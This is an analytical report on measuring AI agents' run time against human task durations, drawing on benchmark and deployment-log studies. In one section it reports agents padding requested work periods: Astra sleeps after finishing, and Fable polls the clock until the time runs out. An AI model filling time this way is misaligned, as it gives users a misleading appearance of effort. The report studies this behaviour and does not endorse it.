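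In the Jellyfish data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90. Jellyfish concludes that the new model lets agents run longer. But 90 minutes is within the range for Opus 4.6, and the early rise may have occurred because the first people to try a new model were those who already gave agents the longest jobs.

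Jellyfish also describes long-running agents as more productive. Turns in the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th percentile. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with a median of one minute, so they probably produced fewer commits per hour. Because run time is an input, more output from a much longer run doesn't show that the agent used its time well.

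### Why token counts grow so quickly

A token count can include what the model reads, what it writes, or both. These counts can differ widely because an agent usually rereads the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, at every step. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, almost 300 read for each one written. About 96% of the tokens they read came from a cache, which stores text the model has already processed.

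Suppose that each step adds c tokens to the conversation and the agent rereads everything each time. After n steps, it has read this many tokens in total:

c × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the agent rereads the whole context at every step, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 5,050,000 over 100. The longer run reads about 92 times as many tokens but takes only about ten times as long, if every step takes the same time.

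This formula can stop holding when a conversation approaches the model's context limit. The harness may then replace the conversation with a summary, so later steps read fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues identified such summaries in 18.4% of Codex sessions but only 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, probably because Codex had a smaller context window. Two agents could therefore do the same work in the same number of steps but read very different numbers of tokens.

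Token use is also only loosely related to the amount of code people keep. Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code used roughly three times as many tokens per 100 lines of committed code as sessions in which the user and agent both contributed. The two groups of sessions may have involved different tasks, so this doesn't prove that human help saves tokens.

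### The horizon a task requires and the horizon a run realises

Wang and colleagues call the length a task demands its required horizon, and the length of the actual run the realised horizon. The office agent that messaged the wrong colleague had a long run, with 98 actions over 22 minutes, but it made only two changes to outside systems.

Wang and colleagues therefore call a task long-horizon when success depends on remembering earlier information, tracking how steps depend on each other, or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. Their definition doesn't set a number of steps.

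In a failed run, most of the logged activity can come after the mistake that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all on benchmark tasks, and traced each failure to the earliest mistake that led to it. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Claude did the annotation. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how much failure lengthens the average run.

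Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), a blog post about the study of Microsoft's Copilot logs, reports that tool failures occurred in 9% of turns and that these turns contained 36 model calls on average, which it describes as four times the session median. This compares an average for turns with a median for whole sessions, and a few very long turns can raise an average. Failures may also be more common in long turns because an agent that makes more tool calls has more chances for one to fail.

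Failures can also shorten logged runs. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection that Wang and colleagues checked, a content filter stopped the model directing the other agents. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anthropic reports that 17% of user interruptions in Claude Code happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Duration alone therefore can't show whether a short run ended in quick success, a crash or an interruption by an impatient user.

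## How human hours convert into agent run time

A benchmark supplies the human's time and a deployment log supplies the agent's. To get from one to the other, it helps to know how an agent spends its minutes. An agent alternates between writing text and running tools, so its run time is roughly

run time = number of actions × (generation time + tool time) + waiting

Generation time is the number of tokens the model writes for each action divided by the number it writes per second. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models its simulated agents with similar quantities, plus the delay before the model's first token.

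Suppose a skilled human completes a task in 120 minutes and an agent completes it in 60 actions. For each action, the agent writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, which takes 10 seconds, and then a tool runs for another 10 seconds. With no other waiting, the run takes 60 × 20 seconds, or 20 minutes. The conversion ratio is 120 / 20 = 6.

The agent's 20-minute run time does not depend on the human's 120 minutes. If a better baseline showed that people need only 60 minutes, the ratio of human time to agent time would fall from 6 to 3, even though the agent had not changed.

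The example is fairly close to the averages from everyday coding. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the average step took 11.5 seconds of generation and 16.8 seconds of tool time. Sixty such steps would take about 28 minutes, for a ratio of 4.2. But the medians were 4.9 and 0.1 seconds, and 60 steps at those speeds would take five minutes, for a ratio of 24. A few slow steps can take up most of a run, so multiplying the median step time by the number of steps can greatly underestimate the total.

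Generation also tends to slow down as the conversation grows. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex generated a median of about 43 tokens a second with roughly 12,000 to 23,000 tokens of input, and about 29 with around 185,000. At those speeds, 500 tokens take about 12 seconds with the shorter input and 17 with the longer.

Waiting can take as long as either part of the loop. In the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, starting the agent and its container (an isolated environment for running software) took 31–48% of the total time. If start-up took 40% of the total in the invented example, the 20 active minutes would become a 33-minute run and the ratio would be 3.6. A developer whose environment is already running would avoid most of that delay.

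### Why agents usually finish sooner

According to METR, agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, though many also write code much faster. In the formula, cutting actions has a larger effect than speeding up generation, because each action removed saves both generation time and tool time. Halving the number of actions shortens the hypothetical run to 10 minutes, while halving generation time shortens it only to 15.

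A comparison of two models shows the same effect. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks that required finding and running a specialised model, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. On three of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 13.5 steps and 244 seconds, and Qwen3.5-397B averaged 24.7 steps and 342 seconds. Claude typically took fewer steps per minute but finished sooner because it needed fewer steps in total. Its results were slightly worse, however. Time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes cut off the longest runs of both models.

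METR's comparison covers only tasks that agents complete, most of which are software tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. One agent, Agent S2, took over 40 minutes on a single task. Another, GTA1, completed the same task in 54 steps but took almost twice as long, or roughly a minute and a half per step. Nearly all of this time went to calling AI models, mainly to plan and to judge possible actions. The conversion ratio is below 1 for any task that a person can do faster than the agent.

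The advantage may also shrink on harder work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR has found that agents often solve simple, low-budget tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, an older METR study of machine learning research, found that agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times faster than human experts, but this doesn't necessarily mean they find a good solution ten times sooner.

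METR gives two reasons for not publishing exact run times, and they affect different parts of the formula. The company serving the model determines how many tokens it generates per second, while the harness and test environment affect the number of actions and how long each tool takes. Anthropic similarly notes that elapsed time in Claude Code depends on the model's speed and the user's computing environment. A published run time would therefore depend on the particular setup as much as on the model.

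### What faster generation leaves unchanged

If generation becomes 2.5 times faster in the invented example, writing 500 tokens takes 4 seconds instead of 10. The tool still takes 10 seconds, so the run takes 60 × 14 seconds, or 14 minutes, and the ratio rises from 6 to 8.6. Even instant generation would leave 10 minutes of tool time and a ratio of 12.

Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of this speed-up. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes it as the same model configured to favour speed over cost. Anthropic now offers the mode on newer models instead, including Opus 5.5. OpenAI also sells extra speed, and its *Fast mode* prices GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the standard rate.

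The factor of 2.5 is a maximum, and Anthropic says the gain is mainly in tokens per second, not in the time to the first token. Zhu and colleagues estimated this delay at about three seconds per step for Codex. If the delay made up three of the ten seconds of generation in the example and Fast Mode did not shorten it, the ten seconds would fall to 5.8 instead of 4. The run would then take 15.8 minutes, for a ratio of 7.6.

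The benefit also depends on tool time's share of the run, which varies widely. *SPORK* (2026) measured shares of 16% on tau2-bench, where agents query simulated company databases, and 37% on BrowseComp, where they search the web. The table applies several measured shares to a 20-minute run on the 120-minute task and assumes that everything except tool time becomes 2.5 times faster.

| Source of the tool share | Tool share | New run time | New ratio |
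|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, *SPORK* | 16% | 9.9 min | 12.1 |
| BrowseComp, *SPORK* | 37% | 12.4 min | 9.6 |
| Everyday coding, Zhu and colleagues | 60% | 15.2 min | 7.9 |
| Scientific tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, Wiedmann and colleagues | 73% | 16.8 min | 7.2 |

No single correction for model speed would work for all of these. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that agents spent most of their time on model inference in every benchmark it studied, while Wiedmann and colleagues found that tools took more than half the time with all five models they tested. The split can vary even more between tasks in one collection. In *AgentCgroup*, tools took from 0% to 86% of a task's time, not counting start-up.

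Researchers count some generation time as tool time. In *AgentCgroup*, agents using Claude Haiku spent 17.3% of their tool time on calls that handed work to a subagent. Faster generation would shorten these calls too, so a high tool share doesn't always mean the time is fixed.

Users can also speed up an agent by lowering its effort level, which makes the model spend less time thinking. Anthropic warns that this may reduce quality on complex tasks. If lower effort halves the tokens per action in the example, the run takes 15 minutes. That is close to the 14 minutes with Fast Mode, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

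These settings complicate comparisons between logs. One Claude Code session can contain turns at two speeds, because users can switch Fast Mode on or off between turns and the software returns to standard speed when they reach a usage limit. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks. If users follow that advice, Fast Mode mainly reduces the length of shorter turns and has little effect on the longest ones.

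### Failed attempts and human review

A ratio of 6 describes a successful run, but at an agent's 50% time horizon about half of its attempts fail. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success regardless of what happened before, the expected number of attempts is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The expected run time doubles to 40 minutes and the ratio falls to 3. This assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that the user recognises a failure immediately.

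In practice, somebody has to check the result. With 15 minutes of human review after each attempt, an attempt takes 35 minutes and the expected total is 70 minutes. The human task duration is only about 1.7 times this total. Fast Mode would raise that ratio to only 2.1, because it speeds up the agent but not the reviewer.

Only 30 of those 70 minutes are human work, so a user who can do something else while the agent runs saves 90 minutes of labour, although the task finishes only 50 minutes sooner. A time horizon doesn't include how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. According to METR's January 2026 note, calculating how much AI speeds up research requires measuring these times.

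Adding the agent's minutes to the reviewer's also treats them as equally costly. METR's proposed "expenditure horizon" avoids this by measuring the costs of running the AI, computing power for experiments and human labour in money. According to The Decoder, the horizon is the point at which the returns from human labour and from an agent are equal, and beyond it the human is cheaper. METR first applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent speed-up.

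### When another attempt is worth making

The expected run time of 40 minutes assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that they are not. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

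If every task had a 50% chance of success on each of six independent runs, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. METR found that two thirds of tasks did, which fits Nguyen and Fithian's evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty.

After a failure, the next attempt is therefore less likely to succeed. If the agent has a 50% chance on each run of a task in the variable third, its first attempt at a randomly chosen task still succeeds half the time. But two thirds of the tasks it fails are ones it always fails, so an unchanged second attempt at a failed task has only a one-in-six chance of success. A user who kept retrying until the agent succeeded would never finish some tasks, so the expected run time would be infinite.

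A sensible user eventually stops retrying the agent. Here, the user spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt and, after the last allowed failure, 120 minutes doing the task by hand. The times in the table are averages across all tasks, including those the user finishes by hand.

| Attempts allowed | Agent succeeds, if independent | Average total time | Agent succeeds, if tasks fall into thirds | Average total time |
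|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95 min | 50% | 95 min |
| 2 | 75% | 82.5 min | 58% | 102.5 min |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76 min | 62.5% | 112 min |

A second attempt takes 35 minutes, including the review, so it shortens the average time only if it saves more than 35 minutes of manual work on average. If attempts are independent, the second has a 50% chance of avoiding two hours of manual work. That saves an average of 60 minutes, so each retry shortens the average time. If tasks fall into thirds, the chance is only one in six and the average saving is 20 minutes, so each retry lengthens the average time.

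Counting only the user's labour, the second attempt is still slightly worthwhile in the second case, because 15 minutes of review saves 20 minutes of work on average. The third attempt isn't worthwhile, because its one-in-ten chance of success saves only 12 minutes on average.

Retries look more promising when the agent is capable of doing the task. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration. This suggests that an agent can get quite different results on the same task with the same setup. The calculation leaves out differences between tasks, so it doesn't conflict with METR's finding.

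The user can also change the conditions before trying again. In the main experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, the information given to the agent affected results more than the time limit or model size did. An agent that fails repeatedly because it lacks a fact may succeed once the user supplies it. The probabilities in the table apply only to repeated attempts under the same conditions.

### Parallel attempts and divided work

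In the invented example, four attempts started at once take 20 minutes of elapsed time but 80 agent-minutes in total. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If tasks fall into thirds as above, the chance is 65%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

If the user made up to four independent attempts one after another and stopped at the first success, the attempts would use 37.5 agent-minutes on average. Running them in parallel saves elapsed time but often does unnecessary work. It can also leave the user with four results to review, which would take up to an hour at 15 minutes each. Parallel attempts are most useful when an automatic test can identify a correct result.

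The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compares people and agents given the same total time, 32 hours each, summed across attempts. Those 32 hours could be split into four eight-hour attempts or 64 half-hour attempts. If all the attempts run in parallel, the first split takes eight hours of elapsed time and the second takes 30 minutes.

Agents can also divide a single task. If three subagents share the 60 actions equally and need no coordination, the task takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. The ratio is then 18 by elapsed time but still 6 by summed agent time. If only half of the actions can run in parallel, the task takes 13 minutes 20 seconds and the ratio by elapsed time is 9. METR intends its tasks to be hard to split into independent pieces, so three subagents are unlikely to finish them three times as fast.

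Running several agents on separate tasks can increase how much one person gets done in a day, depending on how many agents the person can supervise, but it doesn't make any individual task finish sooner.

### What changes each unit

Each row of the table changes one thing about the invented 20-minute run. Elapsed time is the time until the user has a finished result, and it includes human review only in the row that mentions it. Agent-minutes are the total run time of all agents. The token column counts only the tokens the model generates, since the number of input tokens also depends on how much of the conversation it processes again.

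| Change | Elapsed minutes | Agent-minutes | Tool calls | Tokens written | 120 ÷ elapsed minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 60 | 30,000 | 6 |
| People need 60 minutes, not 120 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 30,000 | 3 (60 ÷ 20) |
| Generation is 2.5 times faster | 14 | 14 | 60 | 30,000 | 8.6 |
| Lower effort halves the tokens per action | 15 | 15 | 60 | 15,000 | 8 |
| Tools take twice as long | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30,000 | 4 |
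| Start-up takes 10 minutes | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30,000 | 4 |
| The agent needs half as many actions | 10 | 10 | 30 | 15,000 | 12 |
| Each tool call combines two commands, with no time saved | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30,000 | 6 |
| The first attempt fails and the second succeeds | 40 | 40 | 120 | 60,000 | 3 |
| A human reviews the result for 15 minutes | 35 | 20 | 60 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| Four attempts run in parallel | 20 | 80 | 240 | 120,000 | 6 |
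| Three subagents divide the work equally | 6.7 | 20 | 60 | 30,000 | 18 |

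## Experiments that time agents directly

The 20-minute run in those calculations was hypothetical. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed real agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to programming, computer use and machine learning research. They tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

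Every run began in a fresh container with the benchmark's usual files and tools. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own time limits, so the agents decided when to stop. Each agent did each task once with a prompt that didn't mention time, and three more times with a prompt that told it to work for a stated period.

### The same tasks at different speeds

With no mention of time, the median run took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 minutes for Astra and 6 minutes for Sol. For a task that takes a person 130 minutes, those run times would give conversion ratios of 10, 13 and about 22.

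A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a better agent, since an agent can also finish early by doing less. An earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used ProgramBench, where an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write the source code from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average and passed 65.1% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 ran for 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. The slower agent's lead was larger in a later round with newer models, where Claude Opus 5 had a median run of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, while Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes and scored 82.0%.

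The harness can also change how long the same model runs. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Fable 5.1 from Claude Code to Codex, its runs took a median of 1.7 times as long on the same tasks with the same instructions. On science and general knowledge questions, it wrote a median of 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex, at about the same speed, but answered 43 of 54 correctly, compared with 48 in Claude Code. The Codex runs also went through a different provider, which may account for part of the difference in run time.

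### Asking an agent to work for a set time

Each task's requested durations usually increased by a factor of four, for example from 1.25 to 5 to 20 minutes. Most were under 8.3 hours, and only four tasks had longer ones, up to 60 hours. Agents could stop early or run over the requested time, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested duration.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Too early | Too late | Typical miss | Increase in run time when the request grows 16-fold |
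|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

The typical miss is the geometric mean of the factor by which the run time differed from the request, in either direction. The last column comes from fitting this relationship to runs of the same task:

run time = a × (requested time)^b

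If the exponent b is 1, doubling the request doubles the run time, and if b is 0, the request has no effect. The fitted values were 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra. With Fable's value, multiplying the request by 16 multiplies the run time by about 1.9 (16^0.24).

Fable's run time therefore depended mostly on the task. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, where its median run lasted 0.3 times the requested period. On one chemistry question with a 75-second request, Fable in Codex reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15. It followed time requests much better on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where b was 0.77, than on the other tasks, where b was 0.16.

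This difference comes mainly from the model. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, b was 0.78 for Astra in Claude Code and 0.23 for Fable in Codex. However, Astra was less punctual in Claude Code, where it finished 27% of its runs on time, compared with 61% of the same runs in Codex.

Logged run times for a model like Astra may partly reflect how long users asked it to work. If more users began to write "work on this for two hours" in their prompts, its turns would get longer even if the tasks and the model stayed the same.

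### Filling time without working

An agent can also finish on time without spending all of that time on new work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used transcripts to classify 158 of Astra's runs. In 14 of them (9%), Astra appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command, which makes the computer wait. In another 74 (47%), it rechecked earlier work.

All 14 runs that slept were among the 49 on-time runs that involved more than answering a question, so sleeping was much more common in that group (29%). During the last fifth of the time, the result still changed or a necessary job still ran in only 11 of the 49. The other runs were not all idle, since rechecking can be useful, but counting sleep commands misses idle time that leaves no trace in the transcript. These runs came mostly from three of the 18 benchmarks, so the shares may not hold for other work.

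Sleeping lengthens an agent's run time but adds few tokens or tool calls. Other kinds of padding increase all three. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, Fable had an answer after about 20 seconds, then called the clock repeatedly until the time was up.

Longer requests usually did not change the quality of the result. A task's longest request was typically 16 times its shortest, yet both received the same score on 62% of tasks for Fable, 63% for Sol and 64% for Astra. The longest request scored higher on only 23% to 25% of tasks, including 23% for Astra, which ran about 12 times as long on the longest requests as on the shortest.

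Part of the reason is that many of these tasks leave little room for improvement. Astra answered 96.4% of the questions correctly in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so more time could add little. It scored only 3.3% in AssistantBench, which involves web research, but more time may not help an agent that lacks the right approach. Several benchmarks also score each task only as a pass or a fail, which hides partial progress. Because each agent had only one run per task and request, some of the score changes are probably due to chance.

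Time matters more when an agent needs to try things and learn from the results. In one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. *AutoDataBench* (2026) found a large effect across a whole benchmark, in which agents write tasks for another model and are scored partly on whether those tasks are suitably difficult. Raising the time budget of one agent, Kimi K3, from 45 to 180 minutes increased its average score on 24 assignments from 0.184 to 0.541. With more time, the agent could test its draft tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty based on how often that model succeeded.

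The two sets of runs in *AutoDataBench* differed in other ways too, and only one agent had the longer budget. The contrast with *AgentTime* still makes sense, because a short budget can stop an agent before it finishes useful work, and a request to work for a long time can keep it running after that work is done.

### Counting events instead of minutes

If each action took about the same time, the number of actions would be a good substitute for run time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko checked this in a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness. The number of events visible in the transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with run time (on a logarithmic scale) in Claude Code, but only 0.52 in Codex. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the number of events accounts for about 83% of the variation in log run time in Claude Code and 27% in Codex.

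The two harnesses ran different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the harness or the model caused the difference. Correlations also tend to be weaker when run times vary little, and OpenAI's models often stopped after a similar time in the preliminary studies. Someone who has Claude Code logs without timestamps could probably rank the runs by duration quite well by counting events, but this would be much less reliable with Codex logs. Converting event counts into minutes would still require some timed runs, because even a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show how many minutes an event takes.

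### How long agents expect to take

To test whether agents can estimate their own run time in advance, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them in separate sessions how many minutes each of the 222 tasks would take them. They compared the answers with how long the agents took in the runs that had no requested duration.

| Agent | Median run time | Median forecast | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast ÷ run time (geometric mean) |
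|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 min | 15 min | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 min | 15 min | 66% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 min | 15 min | 83% | About 3 |

Individual forecasts were much less accurate than the averages suggest, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Astra was good at working for a requested time but much worse at predicting how long a task would take. It can check a clock while it works, but to predict a task's length it has to know how much work the task involves.

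All three agents had the same median forecast, but each agent's forecasts rose roughly in proportion to its actual run times. Earlier models came closer to giving the same forecast for every task. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's forecasts were about four times too high.

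An older set of experiments, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), compared models' time forecasts with actual times on 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models usually underestimated the time, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

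The forecasts seemed to reflect how hard a task sounded. Garikaparthi selected 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder took the model less time, often because it required a shorter or more structured answer. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two of them. But many of the differences were small. In one pair, the times were 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

GPT-5's forecasts also became more accurate at higher reasoning effort. The median forecast fell from 7.8 times the actual time at minimal effort to 3.8 times at high effort. According to Garikaparthi, this happened because more reasoning made the runs longer, which brought the actual times closer to the model's inflated forecasts.

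Garikaparthi then gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six small projects, such as building a web page or a set of tests, with access to a command line and other tools. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, having forecast 5.9 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o failed on four projects, and each of those runs lasted just over ten minutes. Its forecasts for those four were 0.4 to 2 times the actual time, much closer than its forecasts for the two it completed, but only because the failed runs took so long.

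Fable 5.1 and Astra had much smaller average errors in *AgentTime* than GPT-5 had in Garikaparthi's tests, which suggests that newer agents are better at forecasting. But the comparison is loose, because Garikaparthi mostly timed single answers lasting seconds, while most runs in *AgentTime* lasted minutes or longer.

Agents may also need written time information to judge how long they have worked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs had taken, with and without the timestamps and other time information in the transcript. Removing that information increased Sol's typical error from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and raised Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short science questions.

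### Forecasts for a human professional

In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol to estimate how long a task would take "a skilled human professional" and how long it would take the model itself. On average, Fable 5's estimate for the human was about four times its estimate for itself, and Sol's was about three times.

Both models' predicted speed advantage over humans grew with the size of the task, from none on short tasks to roughly tenfold on large ones. The most extreme case was rebuilding LuaJIT, a system for running Lua programs. Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, a ratio of 500. The human estimate is about two years of work at METR's 167 working hours a month. Both models predicted that a human would be faster at tasks that involve operating a desktop computer through its graphical interface.

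Both times in the ratio are Sol's forecasts, with no human timings to check them against. An error in either one distorts the ratio. If Sol's forecast for itself were three times too high, as its forecasts were on average in the main experiment, and its forecast for the human were correct, the real ratio would be nine instead of three. Replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question had a much smaller effect, changing the forecasts by about 10%.

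### Human time and agent steps in OSWorld 2.0

Evidence from desktop computer work fits the forecast that humans would be faster at it. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators tested agents on 108 tasks such as filing an expense claim, which involves collecting receipts from an email inbox, checking them against a bank account and filling in a form. Two annotators timed each task to estimate how long it would take a skilled person, and the median was about 1.6 hours.

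Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. The average number of steps was 150 or fewer in 20.8% of cases for tasks under 30 minutes and 0% for tasks over two hours. It was between 301 and 450 in 18.9% of cases for the shorter tasks and 42.9% for the longer ones. The real increase may be larger, because the experiment capped runs at 500 steps.

Success followed human time less closely. *OSWORLD 2.0* calls a task hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available points on average. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard, as were 57.4% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours. But 44.4% of the tasks under 30 minutes were also hard, and only 11.1% were easy, meaning the models averaged above 70%.

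One reason is that some things that are difficult for agents take people almost no time or effort, so they barely add to human task duration. In a travel booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen. A person follows it and clicks the close button. An agent that works from screenshots clicks where the button was in the screenshot, but the advertisement has since moved.

Completion rates fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed a task over 163 minutes. METR found a similar pattern for software, but with much longer horizons. An agent that completes 22% of 30-minute tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 8.5 minutes on METR's curve with a slope of 1. In January, METR estimated a horizon of over five hours for the older Claude Opus 4.5, on mostly software tasks.

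The scoring rules explain part of this gap. An agent completes a task in *OSWORLD 2.0* only if it passes every check on the final result, and tasks average about 27 checks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks but earned 54.8% of the points. Even so, the results are good evidence that an agent's horizon in one kind of work can't be assumed to hold in another.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also shows how much step and tool-call counts depend on the setup. With one tool call per step, Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps and 318 tool calls per task. When it could combine several calls in one step, it averaged 161 steps and 597 tool calls. Combining calls made the agent appear to do half as much work by step count and nearly twice as much by tool-call count, although it wrote about 150,000 tokens either way. The harness also paused for three seconds after each action, which added about 16 minutes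 to the average run with single calls.

Newer models probably score higher. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's benchmark includes 16 of the 108 tasks, and on those Astra earned 73.7% of the points, Fable 5.1 67.8% and Sol 63.3%. The task selection and harnesses differ from those in the original experiment, so these results only roughly indicate the improvement over 54.8%.

### People and agents on comparable clocks

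Most of these experiments time only the agent and rely on separate estimates for humans. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed both people and agents on the same tasks. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions than people. The human-to-agent ratio is therefore about 8.5 for time and about 28 for actions. Each agent action took roughly three times as long as a human one, so a conversion based on actions would greatly overstate the agents' speed.

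METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, gave people and agents equal total time, so it measures a difference in score rather than a conversion ratio. That difference can depend on how the time is divided, since several short attempts give more chances of a lucky result, while one long attempt leaves more room for improvement. The experiment predates all the agents in *AgentTime*, so it is now useful mainly for its design.

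Neither comparison includes the time a person spends checking the agent's work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, added that time for OpenAI's models. GDPval consists of assignments from 44 occupations, such as preparing a report or a set of slides, and experts judge whether they prefer the model's work or a human professional's. The speed analysis uses 220 of the tasks and these averages:

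- H, the time a professional needs: 404 minutes
- R, the time an expert needs to review the model's work: 109 minutes
- M, the time GPT-5 needs: about 4.5 minutes
- w, the share of tasks on which experts preferred GPT-5's work: 39%

Dividing H by M gives a ratio of 90. But suppose the professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't better than human work. The expected time is then

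M + R + (1 − w) × H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional now finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If they instead keep asking the model until they get a good result, the expected time is (M + R) / w, or about 291 minutes, which makes them 1.39 times as fast as without the model.

| Model | Preferred to human work | Raw speed ratio | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
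|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the least useful. It responded more than three times as fast as GPT-5, but its results were so rarely good enough that using it took longer than doing the work by hand. Even if GPT-5 had responded instantly, its ratio for one try would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14.

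The human times are less reliable than the model times because nobody timed the professionals' work. They reported how long the tasks took them, and other experts checked the figures. A separate table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, instead of 404 minutes (6.7 hours). The 9.5-hour mean would raise GPT-5's raw ratio to about 127 and its ratio for one try to about 1.24.

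The ratio for repeated tries assumes that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. That is too optimistic if some tasks are beyond the model, as METR's results for repeated runs suggest. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula is more likely to be too pessimistic, because the user can improve the prompt after each failure and would review later attempts faster. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the failures come from a poor prompt or from the model's limits.

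Two other choices make the model look slower. The 109 minutes come from graders who were new to the task and comparing several pieces of work, while a professional reviewing their own assignment would already know what it required. The analysis also rejects any result that isn't better than the human's. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they rated only about 29% of it as bad or worse. If a professional accepted everything else, roughly four in five results would pass, and trying the model once would make the work about twice as fast. But about 3% of the losing results would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the time saved doesn't account for the consequences of such mistakes.

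The figures stop at GPT-5, released in August 2025, and today's models are much stronger. A better model would raise the ratio mainly by reducing the work that people have to redo, but review time would still limit the gain. If an expert spent 109 minutes checking each result, a model that took 4.5 minutes and always produced acceptable work would reach a ratio of only about 3.6.

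## Estimates of the human work contained in agent logs

Deployment logs, unlike GDPval, do not include human completion times, so some researchers ask a language model to read the log, or the code that the agent produced, and estimate how long a skilled human would have needed. These estimates, given in human-equivalent hours, measure everyday use in roughly the same unit as a benchmark.

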